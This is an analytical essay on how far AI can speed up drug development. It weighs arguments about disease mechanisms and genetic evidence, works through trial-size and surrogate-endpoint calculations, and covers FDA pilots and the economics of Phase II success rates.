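Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded and runs the drug company insitro, thinks AI has so far done little to supply knowledge of human disease. Her 2026 essay "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands" divides the work into three tasks: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on that mechanism, and matching the drug to the right patients. Most of AI's visible progress has been in the second task. She writes that the industry is getting good at making drugs, but often for the wrong mechanisms.

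By Shaywitz's account, Koller expects AI to transform human health eventually. But she writes that people don't understand human biology well enough for a clever AI to find cures hidden in what they already know. Her company uses AI to find disease mechanisms, so she has a commercial interest in persuading people that knowledge of mechanisms is what is missing.

That claim depends on why drugs fail. In LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), the head of the drug company Nimbus asked whether the industry understands this well enough to know where AI can help. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, which insitro published as a companion to Koller's essay, collects the available evidence. Hwang and colleagues followed 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008, and 54% failed. Of those failures, 57% didn't work well enough, 17% weren't safe, and most of the rest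 were stopped for commercial reasons.

One older cause of failure did become less common. In 1991, about 40% of failures happened because the body absorbed the drug badly or cleared it too fast. Companies then began running quick laboratory tests for these faults early in development, and by 2000 the share was about 10%. Failures from lack of efficacy didn't become less common over the same period. This fits Koller's argument fairly well, since chemists made progress on the problem they could test for quickly and reliably.

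A drug can fail even though its target was right, because it never reaches the diseased tissue at a dose patients can tolerate or because the trial was too small or badly designed. AstraZeneca's experience comes closest to separating these causes. After reviewing its 2005–2010 projects, the company demanded better evidence on targets, on whether the drug reached the tissue and on the choice of patients. The share of its candidates that completed Phase III rose from 4% to 19%. The company said the main remaining cause of failure was an incorrect scientific hypothesis.

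That is the company's own interpretation of its record, and other things may have changed in those years. The improvement also suggests that many failures were avoidable without any breakthrough in biology, since AstraZeneca seems to have achieved much of it by being stricter about evidence that researchers could already obtain. If so, an AI that helped companies stop weak projects sooner could be worth a lot, even if it discovered nothing new about disease.

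Koller's other evidence is that companies concentrate on the same targets. The consulting firm L.E.K. counted about 13,600 drug-target pairs in development in 2024, and about a quarter involved just 37 targets, each with at least 50 drugs aimed at it. Around 100 new targets entered development each year before the pandemic, but only 30 did in 2024. Meanwhile, the number of active programmes nearly doubled, from about 11,000 in 2015 to 21,000.

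Cheaper molecule design could easily make the crowding worse by adding more drugs for those 37 targets. Still, the figures don't prove that ignorance of human disease causes the crowding. A proven target is also a safer investment, so companies might crowd around it even if they had many plausible alternatives.

### What human genetics adds

Genetics offers one way to estimate the value of better knowledge of disease. An adult born with a variant that partly disables a protein has lived for decades with an effect similar to that of a drug that blocks it. If people with the variant rarely get a certain disease, blocking the protein in other people may protect them too. This evidence comes from people, so it doesn't depend on how well mice or cell cultures mimic human disease.

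Earlier research found that drugs were roughly twice as likely to succeed in the clinic when genetic evidence linked their targets to the disease. Minikel and colleagues (2024), whose figures Deep Phenotype cites, estimated that these drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed overall, and 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause.

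Even with a 2.6-fold advantage, most drugs with genetic support would fail. If the overall success rate is 6.7%, as Chancellor calculated, and one drug in ten has genetic support, the supported drugs would succeed about 15% of the time and the others about 6%. Some of the advantage may also come from the diseases themselves, since single-gene diseases are easier to study.

Even so, few other changes in drug research have such a large measured effect on success in patients, and this one comes from choosing better targets. That supports Koller's view that knowing the mechanism matters more than having a better molecule. It also gives AI companies a problem to work on, since software can search genetic data for targets. But genetics can point to a gene without revealing much else. A drug company still needs to know which tissue the gene matters in, and whether a drug given at 60 can reverse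 a disease that a protective variant would have prevented from birth.

### What researchers have not yet measured

Biologists can learn what a gene does by switching it off in a cell and recording how the other genes respond. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and several hundred cell types. Switching off every gene in every cell type would take roughly ten million experiments, even without varying the dose, timing or disease state. Deep Phenotype estimates that existing data fall short of this by a factor of about a thousand. For experiments that switch off pairs of genes, the factor is at least ten million.

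The thousandfold figure looks too pessimistic for single genes. In 2026, Xaira Therapeutics' screens reached 25.6 million cells across sixteen cellular settings. If they covered nearly every gene in all sixteen, they contain about 300,000 of the ten million combinations, and the gap is closer to thirtyfold. A leading screen in 2022 covered about half the genes in two cell lines. If coverage keeps increasing at the rate since then, the simplest version of the map could be finished in the early 2030s, although many of the missing cell types are probably harder to grow.

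A finished map of this kind would still describe cells in a dish. Koller points out that protein folding was an easier problem because it follows the same physics in every species, so a structure measured in a bacterium can help predict a human one. The AlphaFold database takes up one or two terabytes, less than today's collections of single-cell data.

Alzheimer's disease is at the other extreme. Mice don't normally develop the amyloid deposits found in patients' brains, partly because their version of the protein differs from ours in three places. Scientists have engineered more than a hundred kinds of mice to imitate the disease. The two most widely used reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in patients, or 42% when researchers add further features of the disease. A model trained on data from these mice could become very good at finding treatments that work in mice but fail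 in patients.

Plesa (2026) argues in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* that instruments are also a limit. A white blood cell chasing bacteria keeps sensing, moving and correcting its course. The best way to study it is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables, which captures only one moment of the chase. Existing tools can work quickly, measure many variables or leave the cell unharmed, but none does all three. On this view, repeating today's measurements on a hundred times more cells would still miss much of what the cell is doing. Plesa wants new instruments, and Amodei's essay included inventing instruments among the jobs of its virtual biologist, so the two agree more about what biology needs than the tone of the debate suggests.

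### Replies, and which of them can be tested

One reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out human biology from first principles. Transformer counters that meteorologists can simulate the atmosphere because they have equations that describe it, but nobody has such equations for the body. No experiment on present models could refute a claim about what a superintelligence will deduce, so this reply deserves little weight until someone names an earlier result that would count for or against it.

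The idea that AI will find overlooked answers in existing data is easier to test. Published papers, abandoned drug projects and old patient records hold far more than any person can read, and CRISPR shows that an important clue can lie unused for decades. Researchers could have a model forecast which Phase II trials will succeed, using only trials that haven't reported yet so that the results can't be in its training data, and compare its forecasts with those of experienced drug developers. If the model's forecasts were clearly better, the old data must have contained more than people had extracted.

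Another reply is that medicine doesn't need a full causal account. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Shaywitz and Koller accept the general point. "We don't need a universal causal model in order to make medicines," Koller writes, and she proposes smaller models for particular diseases. Shaywitz adds that a pattern AI finds might be useful even when nobody can explain it, provided it reliably predicts what happens to people.

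Hassabis hopes for a much more ambitious tool, a "virtual cell" that would predict a treatment's effect before any patient takes it (Fortune, 2026). Greka also thinks that predicting how human cells respond to disturbances would greatly speed up the search for targets. Researchers can already test part of this by having a model predict the responses of a cell type excluded from its training data. Xaira's model, X-Cell, reportedly made useful predictions for human immune cells in such a test. By Scannell and Bosley's reasoning, researchers still need to measure how well these predictions about cells correlate with results in patients.

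The most direct reply to the sceptics' complaint is that AI will help invent better tests. Anyone can check a new test by running old drugs through it, some that worked in patients and some that failed, and seeing whether it ranks them correctly, which is much faster than waiting for new trials. Getting people to rely on the test takes longer. Shaywitz recalls that when he was at Merck, a team wanted a lot of validation before it would stop a project because of a biomarker, and regulators ask for considerably more before they accept one as a surrogate endpoint.

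Companies also have little financial incentive to build better disease models. A company that invents a molecule can patent it and keep most of the profit, whereas a better disease model may help its competitors just as much. Shaywitz therefore expects that disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies may have to pay for the work. AI could make the work cheaper, but wouldn't by itself change who benefits.

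Checking a test against old drugs also requires some old drugs that worked. There are plenty for many infections and some cancers, but a researcher with a promising new test for advanced Alzheimer's disease treatments would have many failed drugs to run through it and almost no successful ones for comparison.

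## The case that trials and institutions set the pace

Even if AI finds the right targets and designs good drugs for them, doctors still have to test those drugs in patients, regulators have to judge the results, and someone has to pay. People who hold the third view accept that AI already helps medical research, but they think human testing, rules and incentives will limit how much of that help reaches patients, and how soon.

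Emilia Javorsky, a physician who has worked in laboratories, startups and clinical trials, writes in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) that intelligence was "definitely not the bottleneck" in the drug development she saw. She blames missing patient data, the complexity of the body, regulation and badly matched incentives. When her father, who died of oesophageal cancer, was diagnosed, she found a five-year survival rate of 20% in her medical books. When she looked again 14 years later, it was 21.9%.

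Javorsky thinks today's AI tools already help with drug discovery, toxicity prediction and running trials, and the first step in her plan is to fund more of them. But she objects to treating superintelligence as a cancer programme. By her figures, the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion equals 1.3% of what private investors were expected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026.

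Some of Javorsky's evidence is weak. She argues that medical knowledge has grown explosively, doubling every 73 days by 2020, without much effect on cancer deaths or drug approvals. The 73-day figure is a 2011 projection, and new papers aren't the same as new knowledge. The American cancer death rate has also fallen by about a third since 1991, although less smoking and earlier detection account for much of that. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so she has her own reasons to doubt superintelligence's main selling point. But her claim about trials doesn't depend on any of this, because anyone can work out roughly how short a trial could be.

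### Amodei's proposals and Teslo's reply

Amodei thinks trials could become much shorter, and in June 2026 he proposed ways for regulators to help. He wants the FDA and its European counterpart to decide now what would persuade them to accept an AI method in place of an experiment. He fears that otherwise companies will keep running unnecessary tests for years after the AI methods work.

Several of his examples concern the early stages. Computer models of how a drug moves through the body could help companies choose doses, so that trials test fewer of them, and toxicity predictions could spare companies from testing in more than one animal species. Two other examples concern the large trials. AI could predict how some patients would have done without the drug, so companies would need to recruit fewer people, and it could help develop surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and brain diseases.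 He also wants more flexible ways to approve drugs that turn out to "work really well out of the blue".

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, had already criticised the reasoning behind this in February, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She was responding to an interview in which Amodei speculated that trials would take one year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo argues that he conflates the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. A company might be nearly certain that its drug works and still have to recruit 1,000 patients, ship refrigerated vials to hospitals in several states and wait for the disease to run its course.

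Teslo is right that raising a drug's chance of success does not make it quicker to prove that the drug works. However, Amodei's argument depends mostly on the size of a drug's effect, which is separate from the chance that it works at all. The standard calculation for a survival trial shows how much each factor affects the trial.

### How many deaths a trial needs

Statisticians compare the two groups in a late-stage cancer trial using a hazard ratio (HR), the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate on the existing treatment. An HR of 0.8 means that, at any given time, patients on the new drug die at 80% of the rate of patients on the existing treatment, and an HR of 0.5 means the new drug halves the death rate.

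The trial's precision depends on how many patients die, because patients who are still alive reveal little about the difference between the groups. If *d* patients have died, split about evenly between the groups, the estimate of the logarithm of the HR has a standard error of about 2/√*d*. By convention, a result counts as significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Companies also want an 80% chance of getting such a result if the drug works as well as they hope, which adds another 0.84. The true effect must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for *d* gives

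*d* = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)².

By this formula, a trial needs about 630 deaths for an HR of 0.8 and about 65 for an HR of 0.5, which illustrates Amodei's point that effect size matters a great deal. The formula doesn't include the probability that the drug works, so at a given HR a company that is 95% sure of its drug needs as many deaths as one that is 10% sure, which is Teslo's point.

A regulator could also accept weaker proof for a drug already thought likely to work. If the critical value fell from 1.96 to 1.645, the trial at an HR of 0.8 would need about 500 deaths instead of 630, but the chance that a useless drug passes would double from 2.5% to 5%. Finding a stronger drug would be a better way to shrink the trial.

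### Waiting for the deaths

The formula gives the number of deaths a trial needs, but it also takes time to recruit patients and for their disease to progress. The table assumes that a company enrols ten patients a month until enough of them have died, or relapsed if the trial measures relapse. Within a year, this happens to half the patients on the old treatment in the fast disease and 5% in the slow one.

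| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Fast disease, months | Slow disease, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 630 | 82 | 205 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 43 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 20 | 66 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 12 | 40 |

For an aggressive cancer, Amodei's case holds up well. A trial of a drug that halves the death rate needs 20 months and 200 patients, while a trial of one that cuts it by 20% (a hazard ratio of 0.8) needs almost seven years and over 800 patients. A one-year trial is possible if the drug cuts the death rate by about 70%. Few existing cancer drugs come close to that, but Amodei is talking about future ones.

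In the slow disease, the trial of a drug that halves the event rate takes five and a half years, even though the drug is just as good. Early-stage cancers are often slow in this way, as are many of the chronic diseases on the AI companies' lists. Recruiting faster, at 50 patients a month, would shorten the trial to 29 months, but it would enrol about 1,450 people and cost far more.

Osteoporosis suggests that slow, expensive trials can hold back drug development even when most of them succeed. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for the disease, a rat with its ovaries removed. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase III trials in osteoporosis succeed, against an average of 57.8% across diseases. AI companies hope to create roughly this combination of a good model and few late failures. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even among people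 at high risk, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

Teslo concludes that the cost of proving that new drugs work drove investors away from osteoporosis. It probably did, but the disease also has cheap generics that work fairly well, and Scannell's account of Eroom's law would predict little investment for that reason alone. The example would be stronger evidence if osteoporosis had no good treatment.

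Safety requirements also set a minimum size and length for trials. In the 20-month trial, only about 100 people take the new drug. If it causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing a case is about 10%, and a company would need to treat about 3,000 people to raise that chance to 95%. Patients with a fatal cancer may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy 50-year-old taking a pill to prevent Alzheimer's disease probably shouldn't. A one-year trial also can't reveal harm that appears in the third year of use, however many people take part.

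### Surrogate endpoints

If waiting for deaths would take too long, a trial can use a surrogate endpoint instead. In cancer this is often tumour shrinkage or progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Shortening a trial this way can save a lot of money. *Proxy praxis*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, estimates that each extra year of a trial can cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the company's patent is running out.

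These savings influence which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which about 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, against roughly half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise research investment by 7% to 23%. So a good surrogate could lead companies to develop more drugs, as well as speed up the ones already in development.

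Researchers validate a surrogate in two steps. They first check that patients who do better on the early measurement also tend to live longer. This is fairly easy to show but isn't enough, since healthier patients may do better on both. They then collect finished randomised trials and check whether the drugs that improved the surrogate most also improved survival most. Each trial supplies one data point, so twenty trials with thousands of patients give only twenty points. AI can search for candidate surrogates among millions of measurements, but it can't produce the missing trials. Transformer calls this circular, because the data for validating faster endpoints have to come from trials that run at today's speed.

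The BELLINI trial shows how a surrogate can mislead. It tested venetoclax, an established leukaemia drug, in 291 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Patients who got venetoclax on top of standard drugs went a median of 22.4 months before their cancer progressed or they died, compared with 11.5 months for those who got a placebo instead. Venetoclax clearly succeeded on this surrogate measure, but when the FDA issued a warning in March 2019, 21% of the venetoclax group had died, compared with 11% of the placebo group. Infections caused many of the extra deaths. The gap narrowed with longer follow-up, but the drug never showed an overall survival benefit.

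Progression-free survival had been a useful guide for other myeloma drugs, but it failed here because the drug also harmed patients in a way that the surrogate barely captured. A surrogate validated on old drugs is least reliable for a drug that works in a new way. This is a particular problem for Amodei's proposal, since he expects AI to produce entirely new kinds of therapy.

Even a sound surrogate can take years to win acceptance. Bone density predicts fractures well, and Teslo followed a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept it in osteoporosis trials. She found that the science was less of an obstacle than trial data scattered among companies, weak incentives to pay for work that would help every competitor, and a long, opaque approval process. AI could help pool and analyse the data once the companies agree to share them.

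### Predicted control groups

In an ordinary trial, half the patients receive the existing treatment so that researchers can compare the drug with it. A synthetic control arm replaces some or all of these patients with records of past patients or with a model's predictions. Unlearn's *Our response to the FDA's pilot on AI in early-phase trials* (2026) describes the version the company sells, which uses what doctors know about each participant at the start of the trial to predict how that person would have done on standard care. The company calls this prediction a "digital twin".

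If a model perfectly predicted the death rate on the old treatment, a company would need to record deaths only among patients taking the new drug, and only a quarter as many in total. At a hazard ratio of 0.8, it would need about 160 deaths instead of 630, and at 0.5, about 16 instead of 65.

Real predictions contain errors, though, and an error in the control group looks like an effect of the drug. A model that overestimates the death rate on standard care by 25% will make a useless drug appear to have a hazard ratio of 0.8. This could easily happen if hospital care has improved since the training data were recorded, or if the trial attracted healthier patients. The model would have to predict twice the true death rate to make a useless drug appear to halve deaths, and someone would probably notice an error that large. Predicted controls are therefore safest for very strong drugs, but trials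 of those drugs need few patients anyway. They would reduce enrollment most in trials of weak drugs, where they are also riskiest.

More cautiously, researchers can keep a randomised control group and use the predictions only to adjust for differences between patients. Prediction errors then affect both groups alike and don't favour the drug, but the trial still needs real control patients and the saving is smaller. Relying on predictions gives up less in early trials, which often have no control group, and Unlearn proposes using its predictions as a benchmark there.

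### AI in the running of a trial

Much of a trial's length comes from administrative work rather than biology. Staff have to choose hospitals, negotiate contracts, find eligible patients, check the data and write reports. Language models are well suited to some of this work.

The best evidence on recruitment comes from a randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, which *JAMA* published in 2025. Staff were recruiting for a heart failure study. A language model first searched the medical records of about half of 4,476 patients for signs of eligibility, and staff searched the rest by hand. The study enrolled 35 patients from the AI group and 19 from the other. If a company could raise enrolment by the same proportion everywhere, the 20-month cancer trial in the table would take between 14 and 15 months. However, these enrolment figures are small and come from one hospital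 group. A trial of a rare cancer may also run out of eligible patients, however quickly the software finds them.

Most of the figures on using AI to choose hospitals come from firms that sell advice or software. The consultancy McKinsey has said that AI site selection speeds up enrolment by 10% to 15%. A 15% speed-up would shorten the same trial by less than two months.

Anthropic has said that the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time it takes to write clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. The result is a draft, which people still have to check. Even if checking took no time, the ten weeks saved would be about 4% of the average 58-month Phase III stage for a cancer drug. Saving ten weeks in each of the three phases would shorten an eleven-year process by about seven months, and by less in practice, because companies often start the next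 phase before they finish the report on the previous one.

Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, expects AI to stay with tasks of this kind. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes him as fearing that AI will be "surface level", used for statistics and medical writing after the patients have enrolled. He thinks the big costs come from opening hundreds or thousands of sites around the world and enrolling patients at them. The hospital trial suggests he is somewhat too pessimistic about enrolment. Still, a model can't sign a contract for a hospital or persuade a frightened patient to take part. Teslo likewise expects gains only "at the margins" unless the rules change too.

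### What regulators have changed

Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs and advises regulators, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* that the FDA should state which uncertainty each required test is meant to resolve. They say the agency should accept a validated model or a smaller study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial only when nothing else can.

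They give two examples. For a biosimilar, which is a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory instruments can compare the two so closely that another trial in patients may add almost nothing. But for an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has ever tested in people, "no algorithm's confidence can substitute for a real trial". They would also require companies to test their models against outcomes in patients and to open the training data and assumptions to reviewers.

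This is close to what Amodei asks for, since he too wants standards for accepting AI methods. But this principle would ease the rules most for drugs that resemble existing ones, while he hopes for new kinds of drugs for untreated diseases. Such drugs leave the most uncertainty, so they would need the most testing in people.

So far regulators have moved in small steps. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH (FDA, 2025). Companies can now use it in trials to score fat, inflammation and scarring in liver biopsies from patients with MASH, a severe fatty liver disease. Several experts normally score each biopsy, and they often disagree. In validation studies, pathologists using the tool agreed with an expert consensus about as well as pathologists working alone did. The pathologist still makes the final decision. The European Medicines Agency had qualified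 the tool earlier, according to HLTH's *PathAI Secures FDA Qualification for AIM-MASH* (2025).

More consistent biopsy scores could save experts' time and might let a trial enroll fewer patients. But the liver wouldn't heal any faster, so patients would still wait a year or more between the first biopsy and the one that shows whether the drug worked.

Other changes make it easier to start testing in people. In June 2026 the FDA clarified on its website how much manufacturing data a company needs before its first human trial, because some companies had been submitting more than necessary. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says companies can save 6 to 12 months this way. If that estimate is right, the clarification may save more time than the automated study reports.

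In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot that pairs drug companies with experienced research institutions. The agency reviews parts of an application as they arrive instead of waiting for the whole file, and hopes to catch problems before they delay the first trial in people. It says such trials can take up to two years in the United States and finish much sooner in China and Australia.

Teslo had recommended the Australian system for this stage, in which an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. She says trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States, but her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry. She wants more early trials mainly because researchers learn from them how a drug and a disease behave in the human body. They would also provide better data for AI models,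 which are now trained mostly on data from cells and animals. Amodei wants regulators to require less testing where AI can predict the result, while Teslo wants more measurements in people to make those predictions trustworthy.

The September pilot doesn't require AI and doesn't shorten later trials. The FDA has proposed a separate pilot on AI in early-phase trials, and companies and academics have asked it to set specific goals and metrics, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. Without specific goals and metrics, the agency could finish the pilot and still not know whether AI had saved any time.

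### From twelve years to eight

At an Anthropic event earlier in 2026, Narasimhan, the Novartis chief, divided the delays in drug development into three kinds: waiting for information, waiting for operations such as paperwork and recruitment, and waiting for biology. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that he expected AI to sharply cut the first two, which make up about 40% of the time, but barely affect the third. He thought development could take seven or eight years instead of twelve, and that the share of drugs that succeed could double from 8% to 16%.

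Waiting that isn't biological takes up 40% of the twelve years, or 4.8 years. Cutting the total to eight years would mean removing more than 80% of that waiting, and even removing all of it would not quite cut the total to seven. Reductions that large would be hard to achieve with software, because so much of the waiting involves hospitals, contracts and regulators.

By November he was more cautious. *Novartis CEO Questions the AI Industry's Cancer-Cure Expectations* (Zhao, 2026), an article from the Chinese news service Cailian Press, reports that he expected the average to fall from twelve years to eight over the next decade and hoped the success rate would rise from 8% to 12%. Novartis finds that AI saves the most time before human trials, up to two of the four years that discovery usually takes. The other two years of the expected reduction would have to come from later stages, where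 AI has saved much less so far.

Narasimhan says regulators might relax their requirements if researchers could show that they can reliably predict how a drug behaves in people, which could greatly speed up development. But for now he sees no way around testing drugs in animals and then in humans. If his forecast is right, a typical drug project that starts in 2036 will reach patients in about 2044.

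## What faster, cheaper or better-chosen drugs would each be worth

Narasimhan's forecast combines faster development with a higher success rate, and AI companies often promise lower costs too. For a drug company, the most valuable of these improvements is probably a higher success rate in Phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.

### The productivity equation

Steven Paul and colleagues, most of them at the drug company Eli Lilly, gave the standard way to compare such improvements in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). They wrote productivity, *P*, as

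*P* = (number of projects × probability of success × value) / (time × cost).

The number of projects is how many a company has under way at once. The probability is each project's chance of reaching the market, and the value is what an approved drug is worth. Time and cost are for an average project.

By this equation, doubling the probability of success is worth as much as doubling the number of projects. In practice the terms affect one another. When more drugs pass Phase II, the company has to pay for more Phase III trials, so the average project costs more. Amodei's forecast relies on drugs with very large effects, which improve almost every term because they are more likely to succeed, worth more to patients and quicker to test.

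The cost of one approval is easier to calculate, using the same adjustment for failure as Sertkaya and colleagues:

cost per approval = Σ *cᵢ* / (*pᵢ* × *pᵢ₊₁* × … × *pₙ*).

Here *cᵢ* is the cost of stage *i* for one drug, and the *p*s are the success rates of that stage and every later one.

### One company, three improvements

Suppose a company takes 12 years to develop a drug, four before human trials and eight for trials and review. The table's costs, in 2008 dollars, and its success rates before trials come from Paul and colleagues' model. That model drew on data from 13 large companies and from Lilly, according to *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020). The success rates for trials and review come from BIO, and together they give a drug entering trials a 7.9% chance of approval.

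| Stage | Cost per drug | Success rate | Drugs needed per approval | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | $1m | 80% | 36.1 | $36m |
| Picking the most promising versions | $2.5m | 75% | 28.9 | $72m |
| Improving the molecule | $10m | 85% | 21.7 | $217m |
| Animal tests | $5m | 69% | 18.4 | $92m |
| Phase I | $15m | 52% | 12.7 | $191m |
| Phase II | $40m | 29% | 6.6 | $264m |
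| Phase III | $150m | 58% | 1.9 | $286m |
| Review | $40m | 91% | 1.1 | $44m |

The total is about $1.2 billion. A drug that passed every stage at the first attempt would cost $264 million, so 78% of the money goes on failures. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a recent review of laboratory and computer models, gives a similar figure of 75%.

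If AI halved the cost of discovery (the first three rows of the table), the company would save $163 million per approval, or 14%. If AI instead raised Phase II success from 29% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 7.9% to 13.6%. The company would then need 42% fewer drugs per approval at every stage through Phase II. That would save $368 million per approval, or 31%, which is more than it would save if discovery were free.

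The table only partly supports the claim by the business scholar Michael Santoro (2026), on the economics site ProMarket, that designing the molecule "was never the expensive part". Improving the molecule costs more per approval than Phase I does, because the company has to do it for so many drugs that later fail. *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline* also notes the high cost of this step in Paul and colleagues' results.

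Discovery looks even more expensive once the cost of capital is included, because a company pays for discovery years before it can sell the drug. At the 11% annual rate that Paul and colleagues used, the total rises to about $2.4 billion and discovery's share goes from 27% to 38%. Making discovery free would then save slightly more than the Phase II improvement, but halving its cost would save only about half as much as that improvement.

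Some AI companies say they have already more than halved the cost of discovery. Santoro cites Insilico Medicine, which reports going from a chosen target to a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months for $2.6 million. If every candidate in the example cost that little, discovery would cost $48 million per approval instead of $325 million, saving three quarters as much as the Phase II improvement would. But the $2.6 million is one company's account of its own work, and it may leave out attempts that never produced a candidate.

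Cheaper trials would also make discovery matter more. Santoro puts the average study at about $4 million in Phase I, $13 million in Phase II and $20 million or more in Phase III. These figures are lower than the table's partly because a drug often needs several studies in one phase. But even with Santoro's figures, the Phase II improvement saves $234 million, while halving the cost of discovery saves $163 million.

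### Why Phase II has the most leverage

In the example, raising a single phase's success rate by ten percentage points would save $98 million per approval in Phase I, $224 million in Phase II and $171 million in Phase III. By the time a drug fails in Phase II, the company has already paid for its discovery, animal tests and Phase I. Failures in Phase III cost more, but far fewer drugs reach that phase and a larger share of them pass.

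This agrees with the modelling by Bender, Scannell, Shaywitz and their co-authors, who compared equivalent improvements in speed, cost and probability of success at different stages. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano had made much the same argument earlier in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021), concluding that choosing the right compound and running its trials well matter more than speed or cost.

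*Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Roland, Fox and Baker, 2023) reports the same pattern in data from 14 large firms. The paper comes from consultants at IQVIA, which sells advice and trial services to drug companies. In its model, a typical company spends $2.63 billion per approval, including the cost of capital. Moving from the middle of the group to the top quarter on Phase II success would save the company $383 million, compared with $276 million for the same move in Phase III and $246 million in Phase I. Falling to the bottom quarter in Phase II would add $821 million.

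A higher overall success rate doesn't always save money. Roland and colleagues describe a company whose success rate rises from 11% to 12%. Its cost per approval falls from $2.8 billion to $2.5 billion if it gets there by being stricter in Phase I, but rises to $2.9 billion if it lets more weak drugs through Phases I and II, because more of them then fail in Phase III. An AI company that advertises good early results could be in either position.

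Roland and Baker report in *A New Look at R&D Productivity* that Pfizer raised its success rate from the start of Phase I to approval from 2% to around 20% over ten years, with most of the gain coming in Phase II. Lilly's Phase III success rate rose from 17% to 78%. Both companies demanded better evidence about targets and concentrated on fewer diseases. Both also started from unusually bad results, so they would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Still, these cases suggest that a single company could plausibly raise its Phase II success rate from 29% to 50%, with or without AI.

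The value of a higher Phase II success rate also depends on how a company achieves it. If the company understands the disease better, more of its drugs will work and it will save the full $368 million. It could instead use AI to identify drugs that would fail and stop them early. Raising the rate from 29% to 50% this way would require catching about 60% of the drugs that would fail in Phase II without stopping any that would succeed. If the company stopped them just before Phase I, it would already have paid for discovery and animal tests, so the saving would be $192 million. This approach would also produce no extra drugs unless the company used the freed trial places to test other candidates.

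### How much speed can help

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a fraction *f* of the job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. This is now known as Amdahl's law. In the example, the work before trials takes four of the 12 years, so *f* is one third. Making that work twice as fast cuts the total to ten years, and making it ten times as fast cuts it to 8.4. If AI did it instantly, development would still take eight years, a 1.5-fold speed-up. So Hassabis's hope of discovering drugs in weeks would, on its own, bring medicines to patients about four years sooner. Halving the length of trials and review would save just as much.

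Current tools are some way from that limit. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a June 2026 review, says AI may shorten the search for targets and first molecules by 30% to 70%. Even if that range applied to all four years before trials, the total would be 9.2 to 10.8 years.

Speed alone doesn't increase the number of drugs approved each year, either. Suppose a company puts ten drugs into Phase I every year. If discovery becomes instant, its new drugs start arriving four years earlier, but after that they arrive at the same rate as before. The productivity equation implies 1.5 times as many drugs a year, but to get them the company would have to start more projects and pay for their trials.

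Getting drugs sooner is still worth a lot to people who are ill now. It also lowers companies' capital costs. In the example, cutting the time before trials to zero, with the same spending, would lower the cost per approval by about $180 million, or 8%. Each month saved can be worth more during trials. Roland and Baker estimate that one large company would save $145 million per approval by shortening its average trial by two months. They estimate that reaching an average Phase II success rate would be worth $1.3 billion to a different company, which had a poor Phase II record.

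### Can more candidates make up for low odds?

An optimist might reply that success rates matter less if AI makes candidates almost free. A company could simply test more of them.

For every 100 drugs entering Phase I, the company in the example gets about eight approvals. With the Phase II improvement, it would get nearly 14. To get as many at the old success rate, it would have to put 173 drugs into Phase I, and it would test 73 more drugs in Phase I and 38 more in Phase II than it would with the improvement. At the average size of the cancer trials in Sertkaya and colleagues' data, the additional trials would need about 9,400 patients. They would cost about $2.6 billion, even if the drugs cost nothing to discover.

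At today's success rates, ten times as many approvals would require ten times as many drugs in every trial phase. Trials of very effective drugs can be much smaller, as Amodei argues, but that requires better drugs, not just more of them.

Ben Liu writes in *Uneven Frontiers* that over the last decade the number of discovered candidates has roughly doubled, while approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. Liu runs Formation Bio, which licenses other companies' drugs and tests them in patients, so he has a commercial reason to call trials the bottleneck. The comparison also slightly understates the newer candidates' prospects, since most haven't had time to finish trials. But Chancellor also thinks companies needed larger pipelines just to make up for the rising failure rate.

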